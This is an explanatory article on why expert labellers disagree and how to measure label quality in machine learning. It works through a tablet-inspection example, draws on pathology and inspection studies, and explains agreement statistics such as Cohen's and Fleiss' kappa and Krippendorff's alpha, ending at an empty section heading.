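# Data labelling quality in machine learning: why experts disagree and how organisations reach consistent labels

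## Labels, labellers and reference labels

Data labelling means attaching answers to examples so that a computer program can learn to give the answers itself. The examples may be photographs, scans, recordings, contracts or rows in a table. The answer attached to an example is its label, and anyone who assigns labels is a labeller, also called an annotator, rater, grader or reader. Some labelling needs only ordinary knowledge, such as what a cat looks like. Much of it needs a domain expert, a labeller whose authority comes from training or work in the field the data comes from, such as a radiologist or a factory inspector. The expert's label then becomes the standard of correctness for everything that follows, which is a problem because experts often give different answers for the same case.

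In an invented example, a small company makes pharmaceutical tablets and wants a program to pick out the bad ones in photographs from a camera over the production line. Three inspectors now do this work by eye. The company collects 200 photographs of one tablet each, and every inspector, working alone, labels all of them "defect" or "accept", which gives 600 labels. The inspectors know the product well, but their only written instruction is that a defect is visible damage that a customer should not receive.

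### How a model learns from labels

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning that works from labelled examples. Google's introductory course page *Supervised Learning* describes each example as having features, the information the model works from, and a label, the answer it should predict. For the tablet maker, the features are the pixel values of a photograph. The model is a large collection of numbers that turns features into a prediction. For each example, the training program compares the model's prediction with the label and uses the gap between them, which practitioners call the loss, to adjust the numbers. It goes through the examples, often several times, until the predictions are on average as close to the labels as it can get them.

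This procedure does not check the label against the tablet. If an inspector has marked a chipped tablet "accept", training pushes the model towards accepting tablets that look like it, as it would if the label were right.

A model can also do well on its training examples by fitting their peculiarities, so developers keep some examples back. The simplest scheme is the holdout method, described in University College Cork's lecture slides *Supervised Learning*. The developer shuffles the data, trains the model on the first 80% and tests it on the rest. With 200 photographs, that means 160 for training and 40 for the test set. The developer shows the trained model only the features of the test examples and counts how often its predictions match the labels. This is risky with a small collection, because the 40 test photographs may by chance be easier or harder than typical photographs of tablets.

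Regulators also address the separation of training and test data. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and testing data as data used for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, asks manufacturers how they keep test data away from the development process and says that test data should generally come from different clinical sites.

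### Wrong labels in training and in testing

A wrong label does different damage in the training set than in the test set. In the training set, correct labels on similar examples can outweigh it. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, mention that earlier researchers saw no major problem with wrong training labels, partly because techniques exist for learning from noisy labels and partly because many researchers believe deep neural networks are naturally robust to them. This reasoning holds best for scattered mistakes. If all three inspectors overlook one kind of hairline crack, there are no correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones, and the model learns to overlook that kind of crack too.

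A wrong label in the test set distorts the model's measured accuracy but does not affect its training. If an inspector has labelled a cracked tablet "accept", a model is marked wrong for flagging the crack and right for repeating the inspector's mistake. With 40 test photographs, each such label changes the measured accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, and nobody can detect the error from the score.

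Such labels are common even in widely used test sets. Northcutt and colleagues searched ten of these sets, which covered images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious examples, and five crowd workers then judged each one, or only a sample where there were too many to check. The researchers estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches.

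A small percentage of wrong labels can badly distort a score if the errors are concentrated among the cases used to calculate it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, ran a model over 736,083 retina photographs from a Chinese screening programme for diabetic eye disease. The model caught 79.6% of the photographs that human graders had marked as needing referral. Ophthalmologists then re-examined a sample of the photographs on which the model and the label disagreed. Extrapolating from this sample, the researchers estimated that only 1.2% of all labels were wrong, but that correcting for these errors raised the model's figure to 92.1%.

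The jump came from correcting labels in a small group of photographs. Only about 6% of the photographs were labelled "refer", and the model had apparently missed 9,339 of those. In the re-examined sample, 63.6% of such misses had never needed referral, which would be roughly 5,900 of the 9,339. The corrected figure probably makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because nobody rechecked the photographs on which the model and the label agreed, and both can be wrong about the same photograph.

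### From the task to the stored label

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They divide the labelling process into four stages: designing the task, choosing labellers and collecting their labels, assessing quality, and improving what falls short and deciding on each final label. Teams may go through these stages more than once.

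Someone first has to choose the possible labels. The tablet maker has two, but it could have had separate labels for chips, cracks and stains. The choice affects what a model can do and how well it appears to perform. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), which argues that people construct every "ground truth", describes a project to classify the surface of Mars. With 14 terrain types, the model reached 74% accuracy. The investigators then sorted the same pixels into 5 coarser types, and a new model reached 92%. Which scheme is right depends on what the map is for.

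The team also has to choose the unit that gets a label. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team switched from labelling sentences to labelling longer stretches of talk because it expected labellers to agree more. The drawback was that a remark repeated several times in one exchange counted only once.

The labelling guideline is the written rules and examples for deciding which label a case should get. In *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021) interviewed twelve people on teams that develop AI for medical images. A doctor assessing glaucoma risk in a clinic has the patient's history, eye-pressure readings and visual field tests, but a doctor labelling images has only one photograph of the retina, so the guideline must define the visible features that count. Some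 guidelines also indicated roughly how common the disease was in the batch, because a doctor who keeps finding more of it than a clinic would produce may become reluctant to label further cases as diseased.

The labellers then work through the cases. The FDA's draft recommends that each of them judge without knowing the others' decisions. Agreement means little if the second labeller has seen the first one's answer. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees mostly checked the finished labels by looking over a portion by eye, calculating how often labellers agreed, or comparing the labels with a trusted subset, a small part of the data labelled with extra care.

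When a case has several labels, somebody usually has to derive a single label from them, a step that Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call reduction. Majority vote takes the label that most labellers chose. Adjudication settles a disputed label by discussion or by the decision of a further expert. The retina programme in Wang and colleagues' study used a limited form of adjudication. One grader assessed every photograph, and a second grader assessed all those marked positive but only a random 15% of those marked negative, so the final label for the other 85% of negatives came from one grader. When the two graders disagreed, a more senior grader decided.

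The reference label is the final label recorded in the file, which developers treat as correct for training or scoring, however they obtained it. It is more commonly called "ground truth", a name that suggests more certainty. The FDA prefers "reference standard", which it defines more modestly as the "best available representative truth".

Even storing labels can lose information. Högberg and colleagues describe a popular dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. The compiler worked from a field guide that listed some mushrooms as being of unknown edibility, and grouped those with the poisonous ones. That is a sensible safety precaution, but the dataset no longer shows which mushrooms were unknown, so a model trained on it cannot learn the difference. The tablet maker can avoid this kind of loss by keeping all three inspectors' original labels beside the combined one.

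### Label error and label inconsistency

A label error is a label that is wrong by the task's definition. Wang and colleagues found clear cases among photographs that needed referral but were labelled as not needing it. The most common probable reason, in about 42% of these photographs, was that the grader had missed laser spots on the retina. These labels were errors because the screening rules covered such eyes and the spots were visible in the photograph.

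Labels are inconsistent when the same or equivalent cases receive different labels, whether or not anyone can show that one of them is wrong. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, experts rating one retina photograph for glaucoma risk used all four levels of a four-point scale. If the photograph has one right answer, three of those levels are wrong, but nobody can tell from the labels alone which three, or why the experts disagreed. The cause may be the experts' training, the wording of the guideline or the photograph itself.

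Either fault can occur without the other. If all three inspectors overlook the same crack, their labels are consistent but wrong. If they disagree about a faint speck, their labels are inconsistent, but it is hard to say that any of them made an error when their instructions don't specify whether a speck counts as damage.

### Why specialists label, and why each case gets so few labels

Cheaper labellers are good enough for many tasks, but Högberg and colleagues point out that identifying a malignant tumour on a scan is not one of them. The need for expertise can also vary within a single image. In *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs*, more experienced radiologists generally did better work on complex structures, while less experienced staff achieved satisfactory results on simple ones.

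Expert time is also scarce. Seven of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that constraints such as cost and time kept them from using experts regularly. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a 2026 paper on detecting eye disease, describes expert time as the tightest practical limit, ahead of computing power and data, and notes that studies rarely report how long an image takes to label.

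The shortage affects how organisations distribute their labels. *Quality Control Challenges in Crowdsourcing Medical Labeling* (Hutson, Kanzheleva and colleagues, 2019) describes four labelling efforts for eye diseases at Google Health. In the largest, 38 graders labelled 52,238 images, with one grade per image. The three sets in which several specialists graded the same image were far smaller, with 891 to 1,519 images and a nominal three or nine grades per image. Because each image in the large set has only one grade, nobody can tell how many of them the graders would have disagreed on.

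Projects with the resources to label some data more carefully tend to choose the test set. For *Efficient labelling for efficient deep learning*, clinicians with a combined limit of five hours labelled 3,323 heart scans, a little over five seconds per image, and each scan got one label from one person. Only the 333 test images got more labels, a second from the same clinician and an independent one from another clinician. *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks for Tumors* divides the effort similarly. Two expert radiologists outlined the tumours in the test scans from scratch and resolved their differences by consensus, whereas for the training scans a program drafted the outlines and doctors corrected them. This priority makes sense because a bad test label distorts the score of every model tested on it.

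Language models now do much of the simpler labelling that crowds of workers and volunteers once did, and *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) argues that limited expert effort should go to the difficult cases that remain. Expert labels are still used to check machine labels, and *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) stresses the need for a high-quality benchmark. However, *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviews 93 papers from computational social science and reports that a large fraction recommend machine labelling without rigorous validation.

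The tablet maker also had to ration its inspectors' time. It used 600 judgements to label 200 photographs three times each, but could have used them to label 600 photographs once each. A model might have learned more from the larger collection, but the company could not have seen where its inspectors disagreed.

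## Why experts label the same case differently

Suppose the tablet maker compares its 600 labels and finds 30 photographs on which one inspector disagrees with the other two. Carelessness will explain some of these disagreements. Others may arise because the written instruction doesn't cover specks, or because a photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell a crack from a shadow. The company needs to know the cause of each disagreement, because retraining an inspector won't help if the photograph is blurred.

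### Five sources of labelling problems

Harvey and colleagues identify five sources of labelling problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the labeller. They drew the list from interviews and a review of literature dating back to 1972. All the interviewees were North American researchers in law, education or general-purpose machine learning, so applying the list to clinics and factories is an extension, though it seems a natural one.

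Error means that the labeller did not follow the instructions. Some crowd workers cheat, but the interviewees talked more about honest mistakes. They attributed these to tiredness or to shortcuts, such as judging the mood of a text from its keywords without reading it carefully. For example, a tired inspector might accept a plainly chipped tablet at the end of a shift. Feedback and retraining may help, and if they don't, the company can discard that inspector's labels.

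A case is ambiguous when the instructions do not contain enough information to settle its label, as with the faint speck. Feedback does not help, because there is no rule to remind labellers of. The company has to write one or change the set of labels, for instance by adding "blemish" between "defect" and "accept".

Sometimes the information is missing from the data, as when glare hides half of a tablet. Harvey and colleagues call this impossibility and distinguish it from ambiguity, because rewording the instructions can't fix it. The company would have to process the photographs differently or leave the bad ones out. Teams can also create the problem themselves. One interviewee ran a project in which crowd workers judged how clear websites' terms of service were. Leaving the web code in the text made it hard to read, but removing it risked losing the bold type and font sizes, which help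 make such a document clear.

A label is subjective when it depends on the labeller's values, beliefs or assumptions. This affects even tasks that sound objective, such as judging the skin tone of a person in a photograph. One inspector may think a slightly discoloured tablet would alarm patients, while another sees no harm in it. Harvey and colleagues list the same remedies as for ambiguity: better instructions and better categories. These suit an organisation that is entitled to impose an answer, as the tablet maker is when it decides what to ship. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) calls imposing an answer the prescriptive approach. It contrasts this with a descriptive approach, which aims to record how much reasonable judgements vary, so a written rule would defeat its purpose.

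The last source is the identity of the labeller. If a project is meant to find out which of two answers people prefer, a choice made by an AI system is the wrong kind of data, even when it looks plausible. Similarly, the tablet maker's inspectors would be the wrong people to ask which tablets patients would refuse to swallow, however good their eyesight. The remedy is to use only labellers from the right group.

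Managers often misjudge why labellers disagree. Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that managers tend to treat all labels with low agreement as errors, and that some responded by rejecting the work of large numbers of labellers and refusing to pay them. When many labellers disagree at once, the cause is more likely to be the instructions or the data than labeller error.

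A single dispute can also have more than one source. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues asked three certified sleep technologists to label eight two-hour recordings of sleepers' brain waves and other body signals. Working alone, each technologist assigned every 30-second stretch to one of five stages, from waking to the deeper kinds of sleep. They disagreed on 29% of the 1,920 stretches. The rate in everyday work is probably lower, because the researchers chose recordings with the kinds of transition that usually cause trouble. The three then discussed 30 of the disputed stretches together, and the researchers noted the reasons that came up.

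Two reasons for disagreement came up most often. Many stretches contained more than one stage, and the technologists disagreed about which one dominated. They had also set their screens to different vertical scales, so the same wave looked large to one and small to another. A rule about screen settings would fix the second problem, but the first is harder. Schaekermann and colleagues suspect that the brain can take minutes to pass from one stage to the next, with different regions in different stages during that time. If so, the labels impose a sharp boundary on a gradual change.

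Other disputes came from the order in which technologists worked through a recording. For three of the 30 stretches, a technologist's answer depended on how many times they had been through the recording, because the patterns particular to a sleeper may become clear only towards the end. Three disputes, including one of those just mentioned, carried over from a disagreement about a nearby earlier stretch and disappeared once the technologists had settled it.

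### Differences between people and within one person

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, and they distinguish three kinds. Level noise is the difference in people's average severity. Pattern noise is the difference in how people respond to particular cases, after accounting for their average severity. Occasion noise is the variation within one person, who may judge the same case differently on Monday morning and Friday afternoon.

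To see how these fit together, imagine that the three inspectors score the damage to three tablets from 0 to 10.

| | Chipped tablet | Specked tablet | Stained tablet | Inspector's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector A | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Inspector B | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Inspector C | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Tablet's average | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Inspector C is on average two points more severe than inspector A, a difference called level noise. If the inspectors differed only in this way, A would score every tablet one point below the tablet's average across inspectors, giving the chip a 6 and the speck a 2, but A gives them 7 and 1. A is harsher on chips and more lenient on specks than A's overall leniency would predict, while B is more lenient on chips and harsher on specks than B's overall severity would predict. These departures are pattern noise.

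The two parts add up to the total when measured as variances, which are average squared distances from the mean. The variance of the three scores is 0.67 for the chip, 2 for the speck and 0.67 for the stain, or 1.11 on average. The level part is the variance of the inspectors' own averages (4, 5 and 6), which is 0.67. The pattern part is the remaining 0.44, which comes from squaring four departures of one point each and averaging over all nine scores.

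The pattern part also includes occasion noise. A may have scored the speck low because of a settled opinion, or because A had just looked at 40 badly broken tablets. The company can't tell which from the table. To find out, it would have to show A the same photograph again, after long enough for A to have forgotten it.

With plain "defect" and "accept" labels, the same differences appear in how many photographs each inspector rejects and which ones. If C rejects 50 photographs and A rejects 30, they differ in severity. If A and B each reject 30 but only 20 of those are the same, they are equally severe on average but disagree about 20 photographs, 10 that only A rejects and 10 that only B rejects. Counting each inspector's rejections would not reveal this second kind of disagreement.

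Few organisations measure occasion noise. One interviewee, asked about the practice, said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Harvey and colleagues report that Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) searched more than 80,000 papers in an archive of language-processing research and found 56 that reported whether labellers agreed with their own earlier labels.

### How often experts disagree

Some of the most thorough measurements of expert disagreement come from breast pathology. Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists in eight US states each read 60 breast biopsies from a pool of 240, with one slide per case. Three internationally known specialists had already read all 240 independently and resolved their differences in meetings. The 115 pathologists gave the same diagnosis as this panel in 75.3% of their 6,900 readings. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, an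 abnormal growth of cells that is not cancer but raises the risk of it. When pathologists disagreed with the panel on atypia, they gave a milder diagnosis about twice as often as a more serious one.

Those numbers overstate how often pathologists disagree in ordinary work. The researchers had deliberately filled 60% of the pool with two difficult categories, atypia and ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts). The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* estimates that about 8% of single-slide readings would conflict with the panel's diagnosis in everyday practice, where most biopsies are easier. Even there, a diagnosis of atypia is unreliable. The panel would confirm about 38% of these diagnoses, replace about 54% with a milder one, and replace about 9% with a more serious one.

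A labelling project's choice of cases determines which figure applies to it. If a developer collects extra borderline examples so that a model can learn where the boundary lies, the project's conditions are closer to those that produced 25% disagreement than to those that produced 8%.

In a later phase of the same research, 49 pathologists read their 60 slides a second time, at least nine months after the first. The table compares how well they agreed with their own first readings to how well different pathologists agreed with each other at the first reading.

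| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Different pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

The gap between the columns is roughly what lasting differences between pathologists contribute, and it is never more than 10 percentage points. Most of the disagreement occurs even when the same pathologist labels a case twice. A common shortcut is to have a single expert label everything for consistency. On these figures, that would remove the differences between people but leave most of the inconsistency, which would go unnoticed unless the expert labelled some cases twice.

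Industrial and engineering inspectors disagree too. In one US trial, 49 bridge inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten inspection tasks on seven bridges, with the same information, instruction and tools. They rated the condition of the bridges' parts on a numerical scale, and a single part received as many as five different ratings. The researchers predicted that about a third of ratings would fall more than one point from the average. The results appeared to correlate with the inspectors' eyesight, their fear of traffic and the light.

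SFSA (2022), the trade body for American steel foundries, published figures on operators who marked surface flaws on castings. Two operators' marks matched 67% of the time at one foundry, 41% at a second and 82% at a third. At the second foundry, the operators matched their own earlier marks only 59% and 56% of the time. At the third, each matched their own marks 70% of the time, less often than they matched each other's. This odd result suggests that all these percentages are only rough. The general finding is better supported, because Daricilar (2011), in *Methodology for assessing measurement error for casting surface inspection*, also measured significant variation between inspectors of steel castings and within individual inspectors.

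Other factory studies measure how often inspectors are right, not how often they agree. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See had 82 inspectors of nuclear weapons parts check 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They caught 85% of the defective parts but also rejected 35% of the good ones. Their disagreement on the good parts could have been zero, if they all rejected the same ones, or roughly 45% between any two inspectors, if each rejected a random 35%. See also tested whether the inspectors' own confidence ratings could guide repeat inspections, but this did not work well; experts may be quite sure of a judgement even when it is wrong.

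### Why expertise can fail to transfer to labelling

These experts were all competent, but labelling usually differs somewhat from their normal work. The pathologists had only one slide, the woman's age and the type of biopsy, whereas in practice they could have asked for more slides or shown the case to a colleague. The doctors who judge glaucoma risk from one photograph also lack context they would normally have, as would the tablet maker's inspectors if they were used to turning tablets over by hand. Experts make different assumptions about the missing information.

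Much of what experts know is also hard to put into words. An inspector may distrust a certain dullness on a tablet because it once preceded a fault in the press, but be unable to explain this in a way a colleague could apply. Social scientists call such knowledge tacit, and many doubt that anyone can extract it from a person like a fact from a book. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 machine-learning papers that referred to experts. The papers often did not define what made someone an expert. Experts were mostly used for textbook knowledge, which people can memorise and reproduce, and labelling was a typical task.

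Asking experts to write their own rules does not reliably solve this. The experts in Rair and colleagues' study wanted to sort sentences in commercial documents by the reason they gave for buying something: performance and cost, user experience and reputation, or obligation and safety. A fourth category was for sentences that gave no reason. Because the first labels conflicted, the experts split each of the three reasons into three yes-or-no questions. Rair and colleagues then checked each question's reliability only on sentences where some labellers had answered yes, since a question that rarely applies will otherwise look reliable because everyone answers no.

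The experts disagreed mostly on a few of the nine questions. Nearly half of the sentences that fitted any reason fitted more than one, although the purchasing process required a single category for each. For example, a sentence about a certified, energy-saving pump could reasonably count as cost or compliance. Experts could understand the sentence perfectly and still disagree, because their scheme had no rule for choosing between the two.

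Experts tend to agree less when the categories are unfamiliar, even if they know the subject well. The bridge inspectors agreed less about secondary parts of a bridge than about the main ones, probably because they did not normally rate the secondary parts. They also seemed to have difficulty matching the deterioration they saw to the descriptions on the rating scale. *Towards a New Standard* (2025), which tested a microscope for examining breast tissue during surgery, found that agreement between the same two experts varied with the question. The two pathologists assessed 146 images and agreed on whether there was a tumour in 97.3% of them, but agreed on whether there were artefacts (flaws produced by the imaging) in 84.2%. The gap is much wider after correction for chance, with a kappa of 0.94 for tumours and 0.36 for artefacts, where 1 is perfect agreement. Pathologists are trained to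 recognise tumours but have much less practice in classifying the flaws of a new kind of image.

Experts also come from different schools of thought. Sen and colleagues (2015), cited by Díaz and Smith, found that experts from different communities gave significantly different labels to the same hate-speech data. In pathology, *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy* lists three studies of borderline growths in the milk ducts. In one, five pathologists did not all agree on any case. In another, six pathologists who had first learned a common set of criteria all agreed on 58% of cases. The two studies used different cases, so comparing them doesn't show how much the common criteria helped, but the results are consistent with the five pathologists partly applying different definitions.

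### Whether senior or better-trained labellers solve the problem

Labellers can disagree partly because they lack expertise. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) describes a dataset of damage to civil structures for which several non-experts first outlined defects in the same images. When two of them marked the same defect, their outlines overlapped fairly well, with a score of 68%. But they often disagreed about whether there was a defect, and their score for that was 25%. The team concluded that no majority vote among such labellers could replace domain knowledge, and turned to expert review.

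Further experience makes less difference among people who are already qualified. Pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week matched the panel in 72% of readings, while those who read 20 or more matched it in 80%, though the second group had only nine people. Pathologists considered experts in breast pathology, through special training or reputation, matched it in 79% of readings, compared with 74% for the rest, but that difference could be due to chance.

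The three panel members are a harder test of the idea, since they were about as senior as pathologists get. When they read the 240 cases independently, all three agreed on 180 (75%). Each member's first diagnosis matched the eventual consensus 90.3% of the time on average, and 80% of the time for atypia. Both match rates are inflated, because the panel members had helped to form the consensus they were measured against.

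Studies that compare non-specialists with one specialist cannot show how many of the differences are the non-specialists' mistakes. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* (Gomes, Porto and colleagues, 2014) compared the original reports on 610 breast specimens with a specialist's later review. Agreement ranged from low to good depending on the diagnosis. Without a second specialist, nobody knows how many of the differences would also have arisen between specialists.

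Training has a better record when the question is narrow. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (2026) reports on a course that trained 751 pathologists to estimate how much of a lung tumour carries the protein PD-L1, which helps doctors choose a treatment. The participants scored 15 samples on two successive days. They gave the same answer both times in 95.9% of cases at a cut-off of 1%, and in 91.4% at a cut-off of 50%. Both figures are well above the 53% for atypia, but the two readings were one day apart rather than nine months, and some participants may have remembered their answers. The task was also far simpler, because they had to estimate only one quantity and compare it with a fixed cut-off.

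*Towards Open-Vocabulary Industrial Defect Understanding with a Large-Scale Multimodal Dataset* (2025) also reports high agreement among 23 people with 5 to 15 years in quality control, who labelled defects in industrial products and reached a kappa of 0.87 on the type of defect. This is probably the best evidence here for the reply, but besides their experience, the labellers had a template with fields for the product, the material, and the type, place and appearance of the defect. A second labeller also checked the first one's work. If the score compares these two labellers, it will be too high, because people tend to let a plausible answer stand.

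Good inspectors are hard to choose in advance, and an employer can identify them only by measuring their work. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues) puts typical error rates for complex inspection at 20% to 30% and says that training and practice reduce errors without eliminating them. Ann Speed, one of the contributors, had studied more than 1,000 airport security officers with her team. How well officers found threats in X-ray images often depended far more on the individual than on anything the experimenters changed. Yet none of the team's tests, which included eyesight, spatial reasoning and general intelligence, explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

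Part of the difficulty is that inspection combines two skills, finding a mark and deciding whether it matters. *Visual Inspection of Casting Surfaces* reports that foundry inspectors who learned to move their eyes over a casting in a regular pattern examined more of its surface, but still had trouble telling acceptable surfaces from unacceptable ones. If the tablet maker trained its inspectors to look harder, they would probably notice more specks but still have no rule for deciding whether a speck is a defect.

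## Measuring agreement, and what agreement leaves out

If the tablet maker writes a rule about specks, it will want to know whether the inspectors then agree more often. An agreement statistic measures this, using cases that several people have labelled. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published agreement statistics, many of them mathematically equivalent. Four common ones are percent agreement, Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. All of them measure how much labellers agree, not how often their labels are right.

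### Agreement between two labellers

Suppose inspectors A and B have labelled the 200 photographs as follows.

| | B says defect | B says accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says defect | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A says accept | 10 | 150 | 160 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

Percent agreement is the share of cases that both inspectors label the same way, which here is (20 + 150) / 200 = 0.85. It is easy to understand, but some of that agreement would occur even if the inspectors didn't look at the photographs. McHugh traces this concern to the statistician Jacob Cohen, who pointed out that people who don't know the answer will sometimes agree by luck.

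Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, corrects for this. A labels 20% of the photographs "defect" and B labels 15%. If they kept those rates but handed out the labels at random, both would say "defect" for 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 of the photographs and both would say "accept" for 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.71. Then:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

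The inspectors' disagreement is 14 percentage points lower than the 29 expected by chance, a reduction of nearly half. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The statistic suits two labellers who have both labelled every case. A weighted version exists for ordered labels, such as "none", "minor" and "major" damage, and counts "none" versus "minor" as a smaller disagreement than "none" versus "major".

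### More labellers and missing labels

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number of labellers. It has the same form as Cohen's, but observed agreement is the share of pairs of labellers who agree on a case, averaged over all cases. In the notation of *Clinical Scores in Veterinary Medicine*, if r people label each case and r_ik of them give case i the label k, the agreement on case i is the sum over all labels of r_ik(r_ik − 1) / [r(r − 1)]. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the labels given.

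Suppose inspector C agrees with A and B wherever they agree, and calls 12 of their 30 disputed photographs defects. All three pairs of inspectors agree on 170 photographs, and only one of the three pairs agrees on each of the other 30, so observed agreement is (170 + 10) / 200 = 0.90. The three inspectors gave 102 "defect" labels out of 600, or 17%, which makes chance agreement 0.17² + 0.83² = 0.72. Fleiss' kappa is 0.65, higher than the 0.48 for A and B because C always agrees with at least one of them.

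Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, as Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) point out in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*. Scott's pi is an older statistic that pools everyone's labels to calculate chance agreement. Because Fleiss' kappa does the same, it is suitable when different cases go to different members of a larger group, provided each case gets the same number of labels.

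Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the three inspectors, observed disagreement is 0.10. Two labels drawn at random from the 600 would differ with probability 2 × (102/600) × (498/599) = 0.283, so alpha is also 0.65. The two statistics barely differ when no labels are missing. Alpha is more useful when some are, because it can use any case with at least two labels, whereas Fleiss' kappa must drop every case with a missing label. Zapf and colleagues deleted half the labels at random in three simulated datasets. Fleiss' kappa was off by 24% to 26% on average, and alpha by less than 1%. Gaps in real data are seldom so random, and if inspectors skip the photographs they find hard, alpha will probably be too high as well.

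| Statistic | Number of labellers | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or more if averaged over pairs | A quick first look | Includes agreement by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Both label every case | Falls when one label is rare |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | Unordered labels, same number per case | Cannot use cases with missing labels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Any kind of label, including numbers, and data with gaps | Does not separate systematic differences from random ones |

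The table largely follows Geijer, Båth and Wessman's *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025). They add that no value of any statistic is good enough for every purpose, and suggest reporting at least two statistics.

Every such figure also needs a confidence interval, and Zapf and colleagues recommend calculating it with the bootstrap. The company would draw 200 photographs at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculate the statistic. It would do this about 1,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For A and B, the interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.65. If kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.55 after the company introduced its speck rule, the increase could easily be due to chance.

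### Rare labels and verbal scales

Now suppose the factory makes far fewer bad tablets. A and B both reject 2 photographs and both accept 168, and they still disagree on 30 in the same way. Percent agreement is still 0.85, but chance agreement rises to 0.84 and kappa falls to 0.04. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary eye specialists who examined 60 dogs and decided whether each dog's left eye was healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), passing 52 and failing one, yet kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the 53 agreements were 27 passes and 26 fails, kappa rose to 0.77. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports that eight raters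 had 97% agreement on one item but a Fleiss' kappa of 0.027. On five other items, all raters gave the same answer every time, and kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

Some statisticians think the formula for Cohen's kappa is at fault. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out the objection that the formula treats labellers as if they were always guessing. Even when two experts correctly label most cases normal, it attributes much of their agreement to chance. One alternative, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the observed agreement minus 1. Another, Gwet's AC1, uses a lower estimate of chance agreement when one label is rare. For the original table of A's and B's labels, the adjusted kappa is 0.70 and AC1 is 0.79, compared with 0.48 for Cohen's kappa.

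The low kappa for the dogs was partly an artefact, but it also reflected real disagreement. Of the eight eyes that at least one specialist failed, both failed only one. A breeder who wants to know whether a failed eye would fail again learns more from the 0.18 than from the 88%, although eight eyes are too few for a firm conclusion. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each label, calculated as twice the number of cases where both labellers gave the label, divided by the total number of times the two gave it. For the dogs this was 94% for passes and 22% for fails. For A and B it is 91% for "accept" and 57% for "defect", so the company would do well to look at the "defect" labels first.

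Kappa is also limited when one labeller is stricter than the other. One specialist failed two eyes and the other failed seven, so they could not have agreed on every eye, and the highest kappa possible with those totals was 0.41. For A and B, who reject 40 and 30 photographs, the maximum is 0.83.

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, but the words depend on the scale. The inspectors' kappa of 0.48 is "moderate" on the widely used Landis and Koch scale, as given in *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*. It is "weak" on the scale in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, and "fair to good" on Fleiss's scale, according to *Inter-Rater Reliability of Collateral Status Assessment Based on CT Angiography*. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes that Landis and Koch called their own boundaries completely arbitrary.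 Kappa also depends on how rare the labels are, so a target such as "at least 0.6" copied from another project means little.

### From agreement to an error rate

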